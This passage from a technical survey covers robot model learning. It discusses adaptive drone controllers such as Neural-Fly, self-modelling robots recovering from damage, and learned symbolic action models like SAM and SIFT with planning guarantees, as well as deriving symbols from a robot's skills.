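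| Wind (m/s) | Nonlinear | INDI | L1 | Constant φ | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| varying, 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind. The comparison with a constant φ is the most informative because only the network differs. Adding the network reduced the error by 22% to 43%. INDI, L1 and the constant-φ version all lag behind the force they estimate, but a trained φ can predict how the force will change as the drone turns, before the change appears in the measurements.

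Three of the five winds were stronger than any in training, at least for part of the flight. In four of the winds, Neural-Fly's error was about 30% lower than the best of the three standard methods. At 12.1 metres per second, twice the strongest training wind, the learned force still helped, but the advantage fell to 14%.

A network trained on a different drone, weighing 1.4 kilograms, did nearly as well, with errors of 3.4 to 9.4 centimetres. Outdoors, with satellite positioning instead of motion-capture cameras and winds of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres. That is about twice the indoor error in a similar wind, probably because the measurements were noisier. The drone, which is 85 centimetres wide, also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide, but in a wind of only about 3 metres per second. The errors it had in a wind of 12.1 metres per second would have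 left very little clearance.

### Later controllers and what their proofs cover

A literature review in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) still cites Neural-Fly as the most prominent example of its approach. Since Neural-Fly, several groups have changed which part of the model adapts.

*Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2024) lets every weight in the network change in flight. A 42-gram drone using this method flew a figure-eight in the wind of two fans with an error of 5.3 centimetres, against 6.6 when only the last layer adapted, as in Neural-Fly. The paper also proves that the error shrinks to a bounded region, but the proof assumes a limit on how far the network's response to weight changes departs from a straight line. Neural-Fly doesn't need this assumption because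 its prediction is exactly proportional to its coefficients. Good pretraining makes the assumption plausible for winds like those in the training data. The test used the same kind of fan wind as the training, so it doesn't show how the method performs in other kinds of wind.

In *MAGIC-VFM*, Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied Neural-Fly's scheme to a tracked vehicle and a car-like robot. Their network also receives camera images of the ground, processed by a large pretrained vision model. The coefficients still adapt while the robot drives, because deep and shallow sand can look alike in images. The learned term multiplies the motor command, so it can represent a worn track that delivers only part of the commanded speed. The method again guarantees a bounded error.

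A proof can also cover only the model, not the robot's path. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) adapts a network to short stretches of recorded motion and proves that the network's weights end up within a bounded distance of the best ones. The proof assumes that the robot's motion is bounded, which another controller has to ensure. In simulations with noisy velocity measurements, the method had the lowest typical prediction error on three of four test systems.

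In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a real quadrotor carrying 35% extra payload followed its path better with an adapting model than with a fixed one. *Neural Barriers* (2026) combines a safety filter with a network that retrains on as much as the last minute of flight data, and tests the combination on a 38-gram drone in a 7.6 metre-per-second wind from a fan.

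### When the robot itself has changed

Wind doesn't change the drone's mass or motors, but damage can make the hand-written part of a model wrong too. If a motor delivers only half the force it should, an engineer can still treat the shortfall as an unknown term. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) did this for a simulated spacecraft that turns using four spinning wheels, two of which lost 50% and 75% of their effectiveness. Their network outputs a correction to the motor commands, so it is part of the controller and not a world model. They tested in advance which layer most affected the tracking error, adapted only that layer in flight, and proved that the error stays bounded.

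They also tried giving the hand-written controller an estimate of the damage. This improved the tracking when the estimate was 40% for the wheel that had lost 50%, but made it worse when the estimate was 45% for the wheel that had lost 75%. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) offers no formal guarantee of stability. It limits the size of its corrections instead, and reports no instability in its experiments.

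A missing leg is harder to treat as an extra force, because the equations still describe the intact robot. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that could work out the structure of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Engineers supplied the physics simulator and the possible building blocks, but not how the parts were arranged.

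The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then searched for 15 simulated bodies, or models, that would have tilted in roughly the same way. For the next movement, it looked for the one where the 15 models' predicted tilts differed most. Suppose models with a full-length right leg predict that a certain push will tilt the body 2 degrees, while models with a short right leg predict 14. If the robot makes that push and measures 13 degrees, the full-length models fit badly, and the search moves away from them. A movement for which every model predicted 5 degrees would not have helped the software choose between them. After 16 movements, the software used the best model to find a way of walking.

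In 30 trials, the robot correctly worked out how its body was arranged 13 times. Two versions that used random movements and the same amount of computing each succeeded 7 or 8 times, a difference that could partly be luck. The evidence is stronger from the tests after the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The software kept the arrangement it had found and re-estimated the sizes of the limbs. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and the software's estimate was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the versions with random movements. With the revised model, the robot found a new gait and moved forward again, though it didn't travel exactly as far as the simulation predicted.

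These models are the easiest in this section to interpret. Each one is a body that a person can draw, with a length for every limb, and the researchers chose explicit simulations over neural networks partly because they could check a simulation by looking at it. The method had no guarantee like Neural-Fly's, and more than half of the searches ended with the wrong body. The models tended to disagree more when they were less accurate, which gave some warning, but the correlation was only moderate (0.43).

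### Learning the body from video

Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, later replaced the simulated limbs with neural networks. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a network to predict from the robot's joint positions whether its body occupies a given point in space. The network was accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace, but training it required five calibrated depth cameras.

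Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) needed only one ordinary camera to learn a robot arm's shape in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). The camera recorded 12,000 images while the arm, which had four joints, moved through its range. For each image, a neural network predicts which points in space the arm fills and which of those the camera can see. Combining these predictions along each line of sight produces a predicted silhouette. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes, so nobody has to supply a 3D model.

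The arm's software can search for joint angles that put the tip of the arm at a target, or reject movements in which the predicted body would overlap an obstacle. The real arm used these methods to trace a spiral and move around obstacles whose positions were supplied by hand. To imitate damage, the team replaced a link with a bent one. A mismatch between the predicted silhouettes and the camera's revealed the fault, and retraining on new images made the predictions match the arm again.

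The paper's abstract says the method needs no prior knowledge of how the joints move, but engineers wrote the rotations of the first two joints into its equations so that one fixed camera could stand in for a camera circling the arm. The bent link was further along the arm, so those rotations remained correct, and the test doesn't show whether the robot could recover from a bent base. The team also painted the arm black and blue and filmed it against a plain background, much as Shakey's builders had painted their boxes. They had no direct measurement of the arm's 3D shape, so they scored the model on 2D images.

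A person can view the predicted body from any side and see that it bends where the real arm does. Unlike the 2006 model, this model has no parameter for the length of a link. It predicts only where the arm will be for given joint angles, not the forces needed to move it there. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a model that predicts a robot's motion from its motor commands and the view of a camera on its body. The network has to account for mass, friction and motor delays to do this well, but it learns them only implicitly.

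## Learning preconditions and effects with a guarantee that plans will work

The drones and the damaged robots learned numbers, such as a force or the length of a leg. A program can also learn logical rules, such as rules for when pick(x) is possible and what it changes, by comparing the states before and after many recorded actions. But wrong rules can fit the recordings too. A rule for pick with the right effects and no preconditions fits every successful lift, yet a plan based on it might include picking up a bowl while the robot's hand is full.

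*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes a method whose plans cannot fail as long as certain assumptions hold. The method, Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, is meant for settings where a failure would be too damaging or where the robot couldn't replan afterwards. The robot therefore does no trial and error of its own. The program learns from trajectories, which are recordings of the states and actions as a person or another robot solved problems in the same domain. SAM allows an action only where these recordings prove that it is possible.

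### From every possible condition to a usable rule

Engineers still supply the predicates and the names and parameters of the actions. Juba and colleagues also assume that the program sees the complete state before and after every action, and that an action always has the same effects. A literal is a predicate or its negation, so dry(x) and ¬dry(x), meaning "x is not dry", are both literals. Three inference rules apply to each recorded action:

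1. A literal that was false before the action is not a precondition.
2. A literal that was false after the action is not an effect.
3. A literal that was false before the action and true after it is an effect.

SAM begins with every literal as a precondition and with no effects. No state can satisfy that list, since it contains both dry(x) and ¬dry(x), so the initial model never allows the action. For each recorded action, SAM deletes the preconditions that were false beforehand and adds as effects the literals that became true. It doesn't need rule 2, because the list of effects starts empty. The rules refer to the parameter x rather than a particular cup, so what SAM learns from one object applies to all objects of the same type.

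Suppose the vocabulary consists of on-table(x), on-shelf(x), holding(x), dry(x) and hand-empty. A person steers the robot as it picks up a dry white cup, then a dry blue cup and finally a wet cup, which does not slip from its grip.

| After observing | Preconditions of pick(x) | Effects of pick(x) | Wet cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all ten literals | none | not allowed |
| dry white cup | on-table(x), hand-empty, dry(x), ¬on-shelf(x), ¬holding(x) | holding(x), ¬on-table(x), ¬hand-empty | not allowed |
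| dry blue cup | unchanged | unchanged | not allowed |
| wet cup | on-table(x), hand-empty, ¬on-shelf(x), ¬holding(x) | unchanged | allowed |

The blue cup doesn't change the model, and a thousand more dry cups wouldn't either. Someone has to demonstrate that wet cups can be lifted too, because no plan from this model includes lifting one and so the robot can't discover it by itself.

The final rule has two conditions that the hand-written one lacked, ¬on-shelf(x) and ¬holding(x). They are harmless, because a cup on the table is never on the shelf or in the hand. But they make the rule harder to interpret, because a reader can't tell which conditions matter and which just happened to be true every time.

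### Why the plans work

A learned action model is safe if every action it allows in a state is actually possible there and leads to the state the model predicts. The proof that SAM produces a safe model deals with preconditions and effects separately.

SAM's list starts with every literal, so it includes the true preconditions. SAM deletes a literal only after the action has succeeded without it, so it never deletes a true precondition. Any state that satisfies SAM's list therefore satisfies the true preconditions.

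Every effect that SAM lists is real, because the recordings show the change. SAM can miss an effect only if it was already true before every recorded instance of the action. Suppose picking something up also switches on a lamp in the gripper, but the lamp was already on in all the recordings. SAM doesn't list lamp-on as an effect, but it does keep it as a precondition. The model therefore allows the action only when the lamp is already on, and correctly predicts that it will stay on.

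This property extends to a whole plan one step at a time. The plan's first action is possible and leads to exactly the predicted state. The second action starts from that state, so the same argument applies to it and to each later action until the plan reaches the goal.

To guarantee that plans will work, SAM leaves some solvable problems unsolved. Even if the robot can grip a wet cup firmly enough to lift it, a planner using SAM's model won't find a plan for putting one on the shelf until a recording shows a wet cup being lifted. Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model consistent with the recordings allows more. If the recordings show only dry cups, they don't reveal whether water affects the grip, so a model that allowed the robot to lift wet cups could produce plans that fail.

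### How many recordings are enough

The safety guarantee holds after any number of recordings, even one. More recordings reduce the share of problems that the model can't solve. For this Juba and colleagues prove a bound, on the assumption that future problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. With

m ≥ (1/ε)(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

trajectories, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model leaves at most a fraction ε of future problems unsolvable. N is the number of ways to apply a predicate to an action's parameters, added up over all predicates and actions.

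The ln 3 comes from counting the possible models. The preconditions can require each of the N statements to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, and the effects have three similar options, so there are 3²ᴺ models. A model that would fail on more than a fraction ε of problems has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of agreeing with m random trajectories. The formula makes m large enough that this chance, multiplied by the number of models, stays below δ.

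The kitchen has five predicates and two actions, pick and place, with one parameter each. So N is 10, and there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible models. With ε and δ both at 5%,

m ≥ 20 × (21.97 + 3.00) ≈ 499.4,

so 500 trajectories are enough. Juba and colleagues get 324 for a small delivery domain with one truck. Adding more cups to the kitchen doesn't raise the number, but doubling the number of predicates nearly doubles it. The assumption about future problems matters too. If the robot learned in a dry kitchen and then moved to a dishwashing station, it would still be safe there, but it would have almost nothing it was allowed to do.

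In experiments SAM needed far fewer recordings. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, parking cars and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. SAM learned the true model from a single recording in eleven of them and from two in the parking domain. The number of actions it needed ranged from 1 in a sliding-tile puzzle to 72 in the largest parking problem. FAMA, an earlier program with no safety guarantee, never needed fewer actions and often needed more. In the largest problem from the Floortile domain, for example, FAMA needed 52 actions and SAM needed 16.

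The researchers stopped each run when the learned model matched the true one. Someone using SAM on an unknown domain would have no true model to compare against, so they would not know when to stop. The recorded states also came from a simulation and contained no errors.

The researchers also chose only domains in which an action's parameters always stand for different objects. If every recording of an action wipe(x, y) uses the same cup for both x and y, nobody can tell whether the action cleans its first object, its second or both. An extended version of SAM allows the action only where it makes no difference which is true, for instance where both objects are already clean. This version is still safe, but preparing its model for a planner can take exponentially long.

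### Using failures as well as successes

SAM learns only from actions that succeeded. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, also use the ones that failed. Their program, VSLAM, keeps track of all the models that fit the data, a set known as a version space. It stores only the most cautious and the most permissive models, because every model in between also fits.

SAM's model is at the cautious end. Aineto and Scala call such a model sound because it contains only transitions that can really happen. The model at the permissive end is complete, meaning it contains all of those transitions, along with some that can't happen. If the robot can reach its goal, the permissive model contains a plan that works, but it may also contain plans that fail. Where the data don't determine an effect, as with the lamp in the gripper, the permissive model includes both outcomes.

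The permissive model starts with no preconditions for pick(x). Suppose that after lifting several dry cups, the robot tries a wet one and fails. SAM's list of preconditions at that moment is on-table(x), hand-empty, dry(x), ¬on-shelf(x) and ¬holding(x), and all of them except dry(x) were true when the lift failed. At least one of the actual preconditions must have been false, so dry(x) must be a precondition, and VSLAM adds it to the permissive model. Lifting more dry cups could not have shown this. If the hand had also been full, either dry(x) or hand-empty could have been the unmet precondition, so the permissive model would allow a lift whenever at least one of the two was true.

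If the two ends meet, the program can confirm that it has found the true rule, which SAM cannot do. In the kitchen, the ends would never quite meet, because a cup is never on the table and in the hand at once, so no recording can show whether ¬holding(x) is needed.

The version space can also become empty. If one wet cup slips and another stays in the grip under otherwise identical conditions, no rule written with these five predicates fits both events. Aineto and Scala point out that an empty version space means either that the data are noisy or that the chosen language cannot express the true model. For a real robot, this warning may be the most useful thing about keeping both ends. SAM gives no such warning. It would use the successful lift to delete dry(x) and never restore it.

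Aineto and Scala compared the most permissive and most cautious models on four competition domains, made harder by giving the actions extra parameters. They scored each model with a measure that penalises both wrongly allowed and wrongly excluded actions. The permissive model generally scored better when there was little data, and the cautious one overtook it as the data grew, but the result varied with the domain and the share of failures in the data.

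The differences between the cautious and permissive models also show which experiments would be informative. After a hundred dry cups, the cautious model rules out wet cups and the permissive model allows them, so the robot would learn more from trying a wet cup than another dry one. Aineto and Scala expect that concentrating on such cases would speed up learning, and other researchers have built learners that choose their own actions this way. But the experiment may break a cup, the kind of failure SAM is meant to prevent. Whether to explore therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do, and a robot could reasonably start with plastic cups, which are less likely to break.

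### SIFT finds the predicates in a list of actions

SAM and VSLAM need predicates and complete states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, showed that a program can do without both. Their program, SIFT, receives only lists of actions that were carried out successfully, such as

pick(cup, table), go(table, shelf), place(cup, shelf), pick(cup, shelf).

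SIFT starts from a guess that some hidden fact exists and that certain actions change it, then tests the guess against the list of actions. The test relies on the assumption that an action's effects always change the state, so an action never makes a fact true when it was true already. If two actions in a row affect the same fact, one must therefore make it true and the other false. Each kind of action also always changes a given fact in the same direction, so if pick makes a fact true once, it always does.

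| Guess | Relevant actions, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a fact about an object, changed only when the robot picks or places it | pick, place, pick | consistent, with pick making it true and place making it false |
| a fact about an object, changed only when the robot picks it | pick, pick | inconsistent, because the same kind of action would need both signs |
| a fact about a location, changed only when the robot picks something there | one pick at the table, one at the shelf | consistent so far |

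The guess that pick and place both change a fact about the object recovers holding(x), or possibly its opposite, since the test doesn't distinguish the two. The guess about locations is wrong, but this list is too short to refute it. A list in which the robot picks two things from the shelf in a row would refute it. Real predicates always pass the test, but wrong ones can also pass until some list contradicts them. SIFT then works out the preconditions much as SAM does, by keeping whatever was true every time the action occurred.

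Each test is fast, taking time proportional to the length of the lists, but the number of possible guesses can be very large. SIFT reduces this number by working out which objects are of the same type. In a domain with a robot that carries balls between rooms, this cut the number of candidate predicates with two arguments from 16,383 to 12. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), a paper on extracting rules from trained transformers, notes that the running time still grows exponentially with the number of action types.

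Gösgens and colleagues prove that for every domain some finite set of recordings rules out all the wrong predicates and leaves a model equivalent to the true one. The recordings may have to indicate that two different sequences led to the same state. The proof gives no method for recognising a sufficient set, and they suspect that whether a set is sufficient may be undecidable in general.

They therefore tested the learned models on larger problems, checking whether each model allowed action sequences that were possible and excluded ones that weren't. Given five random sequences of 25 to 800 actions, SIFT learned models that passed every test in 12 of 14 domains. For example, a model learned from a puzzle with 8 sliding tiles also worked for one with 15.

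The other two domains were Grid, in which keys open locked cells, and Sokoban. The models passed 0% of the tests in Grid and 4% in Sokoban, even though each sequence was 10,000 actions long. Both domains have dead ends. In Sokoban a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a random sequence soon gets stuck and repeats the few moves that are left. When the researchers added an action for pulling boxes in Sokoban and one for relocking cells in Grid, SIFT passed every test in both. It also succeeded in the original domains when given information about which sequences ended in the same state. Grid requires this information because the robot opens a lock only once in any sequence, from one side, so no single sequence can show that opening it from another side would have led to the same state.

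The models that SIFT produces can be interpreted even though their predicates have no names. Each predicate comes with an exact list of the actions that make it true or false, and the researchers could work out what the predicates meant from these lists. SIFT often found more predicates than were needed. For the sliding-tile puzzle, a human modeller uses two predicates that change. SIFT found 26, all correct but most of them redundant, including one for "the blank is to the right of this cell".

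What the predicates lack is grounding. SIFT's version of holding(cup) becomes true whenever the list records a pick, even if the cup slipped.

### When the log leaves out some of the objects

STRIPS requires an action to name every object whose facts it changes. In a tile puzzle, each logged move must name the tile, its old position and its new one, though a person would just write "up". A robot's log is more likely to contain short labels like "up".

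*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) describes SYNTH, a program that recovers the objects missing from logged actions by using the states, which must be complete. For each action, it searches for a description that fits exactly one object every time the action occurs. If the log contains only place(), the missing object must be the one for which holding(z) is true. For "up" in the puzzle, SYNTH chains several descriptions to identify the position of the blank, then the neighbouring position in the correct direction, then the tile there. *Representation learning to act and plan* (Bonet and Geffner, 2026) reports that the learned models passed all tests in 14 domains, including Grid and Sokoban, and that learning took between about one second and 28 minutes.

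SYNTH has to identify the objects one at a time, which limits what it can learn. Bonet and Geffner give the example of a figure that occupies two green cells, one above the other. "The green cell" fits both cells, and each can be singled out only by referring to the other. SYNTH therefore can't learn how the figure moves, although the rule is easy to write.

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) combines SIFT, which needs complete actions, with SYNTH, which needs complete states. The combined method, SYNTH+, can work with partial actions and partial states. For example, a log of a robot stacking blocks might record drop() without naming a block and unstack(x) without naming the block underneath. Without seeing any states, SYNTH+ first finds a predicate that is true of at most one block at a time. This predicate is holding,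 and SYNTH+ uses it to identify the block each drop() refers to. It can then find the predicate for one block being on another and use it to identify the block that was under x.

The proof that this works assumes that the robot can always return to its starting state, which it can't do after breaking a cup, for example. It also assumes that the hidden predicates and missing objects don't depend on each other in a circle. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments the program also learned some domains where it was not always possible to return to the starting state. Another version needs to observe some predicates only for the objects involved in currently possible actions, which is closer to what a robot with one camera can see.

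Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, use a neural network for a similar task. Their program, DIAS, receives complete states but only the names of the actions, so the network predicts which objects were involved. Alongside the network, DIAS learns a probability for every possible precondition and effect, adjusting them all to predict the next state better. After training, it discards the network and keeps the preconditions and effects with probabilities above one half, leaving ordinary rules that any planner can use.

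DIAS recovered the correct rules in all ten training runs in 9 of 14 domains, and in some runs in another three. The rules it learns are not guaranteed to be correct, and one of its failures resembles the problem of the dry cups. In a delivery domain, it once learned the incorrect rule that a package can be unloaded only in a city with a location besides the airport, because every city in the training problem had one.

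Like SAM, DIAS learns as many preconditions as the data permit. Over the 47 actions in all the domains, it produced an average of 915 negative preconditions, compared with 8 in the human-written models. The extra preconditions rarely affect a plan, but they make the important ones hard to find. Reiter and colleagues also tried using a small network instead of rules to predict the effects. The network recovered the correct behaviour in 82 of 140 runs, compared with 110 for the rules, so the rules' rigid format made learning more reliable as well as making the learned model easier to read.

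### The assumptions in a real kitchen

Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses fitted with reliable sensors. A kitchen breaks several of them.

SAM requires every state in its data to be recorded correctly. Suppose a sensor misreads 1% of dry cups as wet. After 300 lifts of dry cups, the chance that at least one was recorded as wet is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A single such error makes SAM delete the precondition dry(x), and the next plan may include lifting a wet cup even though nobody has ever lifted one. More data increases this risk, since any new recording may contain an error that makes SAM delete a true precondition.

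DIAS is less brittle, but it has the same weakness. Without noise, it learned several domains in at least nine of ten runs. When Reiter and colleagues corrupted an average of one fact per action, it could no longer recover the exact rules in five of those domains. In the delivery domain, all five runs produced models that allowed impossible actions, probably because the noise made true preconditions look unnecessary. Collecting more data for that domain didn't solve the problem.

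Juba and colleagues believe that SAM could tolerate random sensor errors if they were equally common for every predicate or if their rates were known. The model would then be safe only with high probability. They argue that learning a safe model appears impossible if the rates are unknown and differ between predicates and the actions also involve chance, because the data aren't enough to distinguish a real precondition that the sensor sometimes misreads from a condition that merely tends to accompany success.

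The assumption that actions have deterministic effects is just as doubtful. Even if wet cups slip nine times out of ten, SAM drops dryness as a precondition for lifting after one successful lift of a wet cup. No learner could guarantee a plan's success when lifts can fail by chance. If each lift worked 95% of the time, a plan with ten lifts would succeed only about 60% of the time.

The predicates have to be right as well. If the vocabulary lacks dry(x), SAM's rule for pick(x) allows the robot to pick up wet cups after one example of lifting a dry one. The guarantee covers only preconditions that the engineers' predicates can express, so McCarthy's qualification problem remains.

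SAM's rules also cannot describe how the spoon moves with the cup, because the spoon is not a parameter of pick(cup). Juba and colleagues explain how to add conditional effects when the condition involves only a few literals. Describing effects on every object inside the cup requires an even more expressive language.

Others have since relaxed some of these assumptions. Aineto and Scala cite versions of SAM for worlds with chance outcomes (2022) and for numeric variables (2023). Bonet and Geffner mention work on noise and on objects hidden from view, but note that most methods still learn from symbolic states and complete actions.

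The experiments with SAM, VSLAM, SIFT, SYNTH and DIAS all used simulated domains. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) includes a robot trial of a program called OHCAM. OHCAM learns while the robot is acting, chooses informative actions and can handle noisy observations. It can learn conditional effects and effects on whole groups of objects, the kind needed for the spoon. In six simulated domains, robots using OHCAM completed substantially more tasks than robots using earlier learners, and it also learned models for two tasks on a Kinova Gen3 robot. Because it learns by trying things, it suits robots that can tolerate some failures.

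A physical robot also needs a way to ground its predicates in sensor data. *ConditionNET* (2025) describes a network that avoids this step by predicting directly from observations whether an action's preconditions and effects hold. If someone takes away a bottle while the robot is reaching for it, the robot can stop before it closes its fingers. Other programs learn the rules and how to interpret images at the same time. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) lists readable rules learned this way for block stacking, the 8-puzzle and three other standard domains. Bonet and Geffner call the results of learning from images mixed so far.

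Most of these methods still rely on an engineer to choose the predicates, and SIFT's predicates have no link to the robot's sensors. Another approach derives predicates from the robot's own skills, starting from the situations in which each skill works, so that the robot can both use them in plans and check them with its sensors.

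## Deriving symbols from a robot's own skills

If a robot can take a bottle out of a cupboard only when the door is open and the light inside is off, it needs predicates for the door and the light, but not for the cupboard's colour, because none of its skills depend on the colour. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) developed this idea into a theory of which predicates a robot needs, and then a procedure that a real robot used to learn them from its own sensor data.

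Engineers still supply the skills. The robot can check whether a skill could start in its current situation, but it has no list of all the situations in which the skill could start and no description of what the skill changes.

### Symbols as sets of states

Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as a name for a set of sensor-level states and a test for whether the current state is in that set. For example, "at the cupboard" would stand for every combination of sensor values in which the robot is close enough to the cupboard. These symbols are grounded by definition, unlike SIFT's predicates.

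To find out which sets need a symbol, they start from the question a planner has to answer, which is whether the robot can carry out a given sequence of skills. Write I(o) for the states in which skill o can start, and Im(Z, o) for the states in which it might end after starting somewhere in the set Z. A plan that runs o₁ and then o₂ is certain to work from Z exactly when

Z ⊆ I(o₁) and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I(o₂).

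Suppose that reaching leaves the gripper at most 2 centimetres from the bottle, and that grasping can start anywhere within 3 centimetres. Grasping can then start from any state where reaching might end, so the plan is certain to run. If reaching sometimes left the gripper 4 centimetres away, the plan would sometimes fail before grasping. Longer plans need the same check at every step. The goal counts as a final skill that can start only in goal states.

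Symbols for these sets, and a way to compute Im, are therefore enough to decide whether any given plan will run. They are also necessary, because the condition is exact and any other correct test must give the same result for every plan.

### Which skills the proofs cover

Im(Z, o) is the difficult part because it can depend on Z in arbitrarily complicated ways. The paper therefore focuses on two kinds of skill with simpler outcomes.

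A subgoal skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, like driving to a fixed spot in an empty room. The planner can then replace Im(Z, o) with a single effect set, Effect(o). Few skills that handle objects fix the whole state in this way, since picking up a bottle doesn't move the chairs. An abstract subgoal skill brings some variables into a fixed range and leaves the rest unchanged, so that

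Im(Z, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Remainder(Z, o),

where Remainder(Z, o) keeps only those restrictions in Z that concern the unchanged variables. This is the sensor-level counterpart of the STRIPS formula for the next state, and the paper gives an algorithm that turns such skills into PDDL.

If the equation holds exactly for every possible Z, the resulting model is sound. After any plan, the symbols it predicts stand for exactly the states the robot could be in. If the two sides sometimes differ, but never in a way that affects whether another skill can start, the model is "suitable". It is always right about whether a plan can run, though it may be wrong about exactly where the robot ends up. For example, a hand might stop slightly to the left or right of a button and be able to press it from either side.

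Some skills that meet neither condition can be split into skills that meet one. "Walk through the door in front of you" leads to different rooms depending on the door, but it becomes several subgoal skills if the model treats each door separately. Grasping with a motion planner is harder to handle, because whether a path to the object exists depends on the exact geometry of the scene. Konidaris and colleagues call this problem "fundamental and intractable" and expect robots to rely on approximations.

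The proofs also assume that the sets are known exactly, so they cover the choice of predicates but not mistakes in learning what those predicates stand for. SAM's guarantee, by contrast, covers rules learned from data, given predicates that engineers chose.

Those mistakes can make planning fail. In a simulated playroom described by 33 numbers, the researchers first wrote the sets by hand, and a program converted them into 20 symbols. With these symbols, a standard planner found a 13-step plan in under 3 milliseconds, while a simple search that used the sets directly took about 3 seconds. The researchers then learned the sets from examples, but the result was unsuitable for planning. Some skills ended in exactly the range in which the next skill could start, so a tiny error in either range made a working plan look impossible.

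### Learning the sets as probabilities

The researchers therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The robot tries its skills many times. It records which skills could start in each state, and the states before and after each execution.
2. A program divides each skill's executions into groups according to which variables changed and where they ended up. If two groups started from similar states, it merges them into one rule with several possible outcomes.
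3. For each group, it trains a classifier that estimates the probability that the skill can start in a given state.
4. It estimates a distribution over the states in which the skill ends. Variables that always change together form a factor, and each distinct distribution over a factor becomes a symbol.
5. It writes the rules in PPDDL, a version of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability.

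If Z is now a distribution over the states in which the robot might be, the probability that skill o can start is the classifier's average over that distribution:

e = ∫ P(s ∈ I(o)) Z(s) ds.

The program estimates this by drawing random states from Z. Suppose that 70% of the time, reaching leaves the gripper within 1 centimetre of the bottle, where the classifier gives grasping a probability of 1. The rest of the time, the gripper ends up slightly further away, where the classifier gives 0.9. Then e = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. A small error in the classifier now changes the estimate slightly and no longer rules out the plan. The probability that the whole plan can run is the product e₁ × e₂ × …, with each e computed from the distribution of states that the previous skill produces.

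The researchers first tested the procedure on a computer game in which a character has to fetch a treasure. The program produced 345 rules from 4,000 executions of nine skills. A planner using these rules took 0.18 seconds to solve the full game, which needs at least 42 skill executions in a row, or about 3,800 basic moves. But many of the rules were useless. Some described climbing down a ladder from positions inside solid concrete, because no recording had shown that the character couldn't be there.

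### A bottle, a cooler and a light switch

The real robot, called Anathema Device, had a wheeled base, two arms and a depth camera. Its task was to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. Its ten skills were driving to each container, opening and closing each one, turning a switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle.

The order of the skills mattered. The robot needed both hands free to open a container, so it had to open both containers before picking up the bottle. The switch controlled a lamp in the cupboard, and when the lamp was on, it was too bright for the camera to detect the bottle. The open cupboard door blocked the switch. Nobody wrote these restrictions into the skills, so the program had to learn them from the data.

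The data came from 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand to cover the situations evenly. A list of 30 numbers described each state: 15 summarised the depth images, 3 gave the robot's position and heading, and 12 were joint angles. The program turned the recordings into twelve rules. With these rules, a planner took 5 milliseconds to find a plan for moving the bottle to the cupboard and 4 milliseconds to find one for the opposite direction. Aligning the camera data sometimes took 45 seconds.

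To move the bottle to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, turned off the lamp, opened the door, and then went back for the bottle. It also completed the task in the other direction. Konidaris and colleagues describe these two runs without giving a success rate and call the demonstration "very limited".

The learned rules also give a probability for each plan. Take a two-skill plan in which the robot, standing at the open cupboard with the lamp off, picks up the bottle and puts it back. The model gives picking up a probability of 0.9441. Afterwards the symbol for a full hand is true, and from that state putting down has a probability of 0.9303. The plan's probability is

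0.9441 × 0.9303 ≈ 0.878.

The missing 12% is uncertainty about whether the skills can start. It doesn't include the chance of dropping the bottle, which neither rule lists as an outcome.

Some of the other probabilities are wrong. The model gives a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch, because an error in compressing one depth image made the switch appear to have flipped. The 24% chance that closing the cupboard turns on the lamp is probably an artefact too. But the 8% failure rate for opening the cooler is real, since the lid bounced shut in one of 13 attempts. Multiplying the learned probabilities for the whole cooler-to-cupboard plan gives only about a 44% chance of success, largely because of errors like the one with the switch. The robot checks its symbols and replans after every skill, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily stop it.

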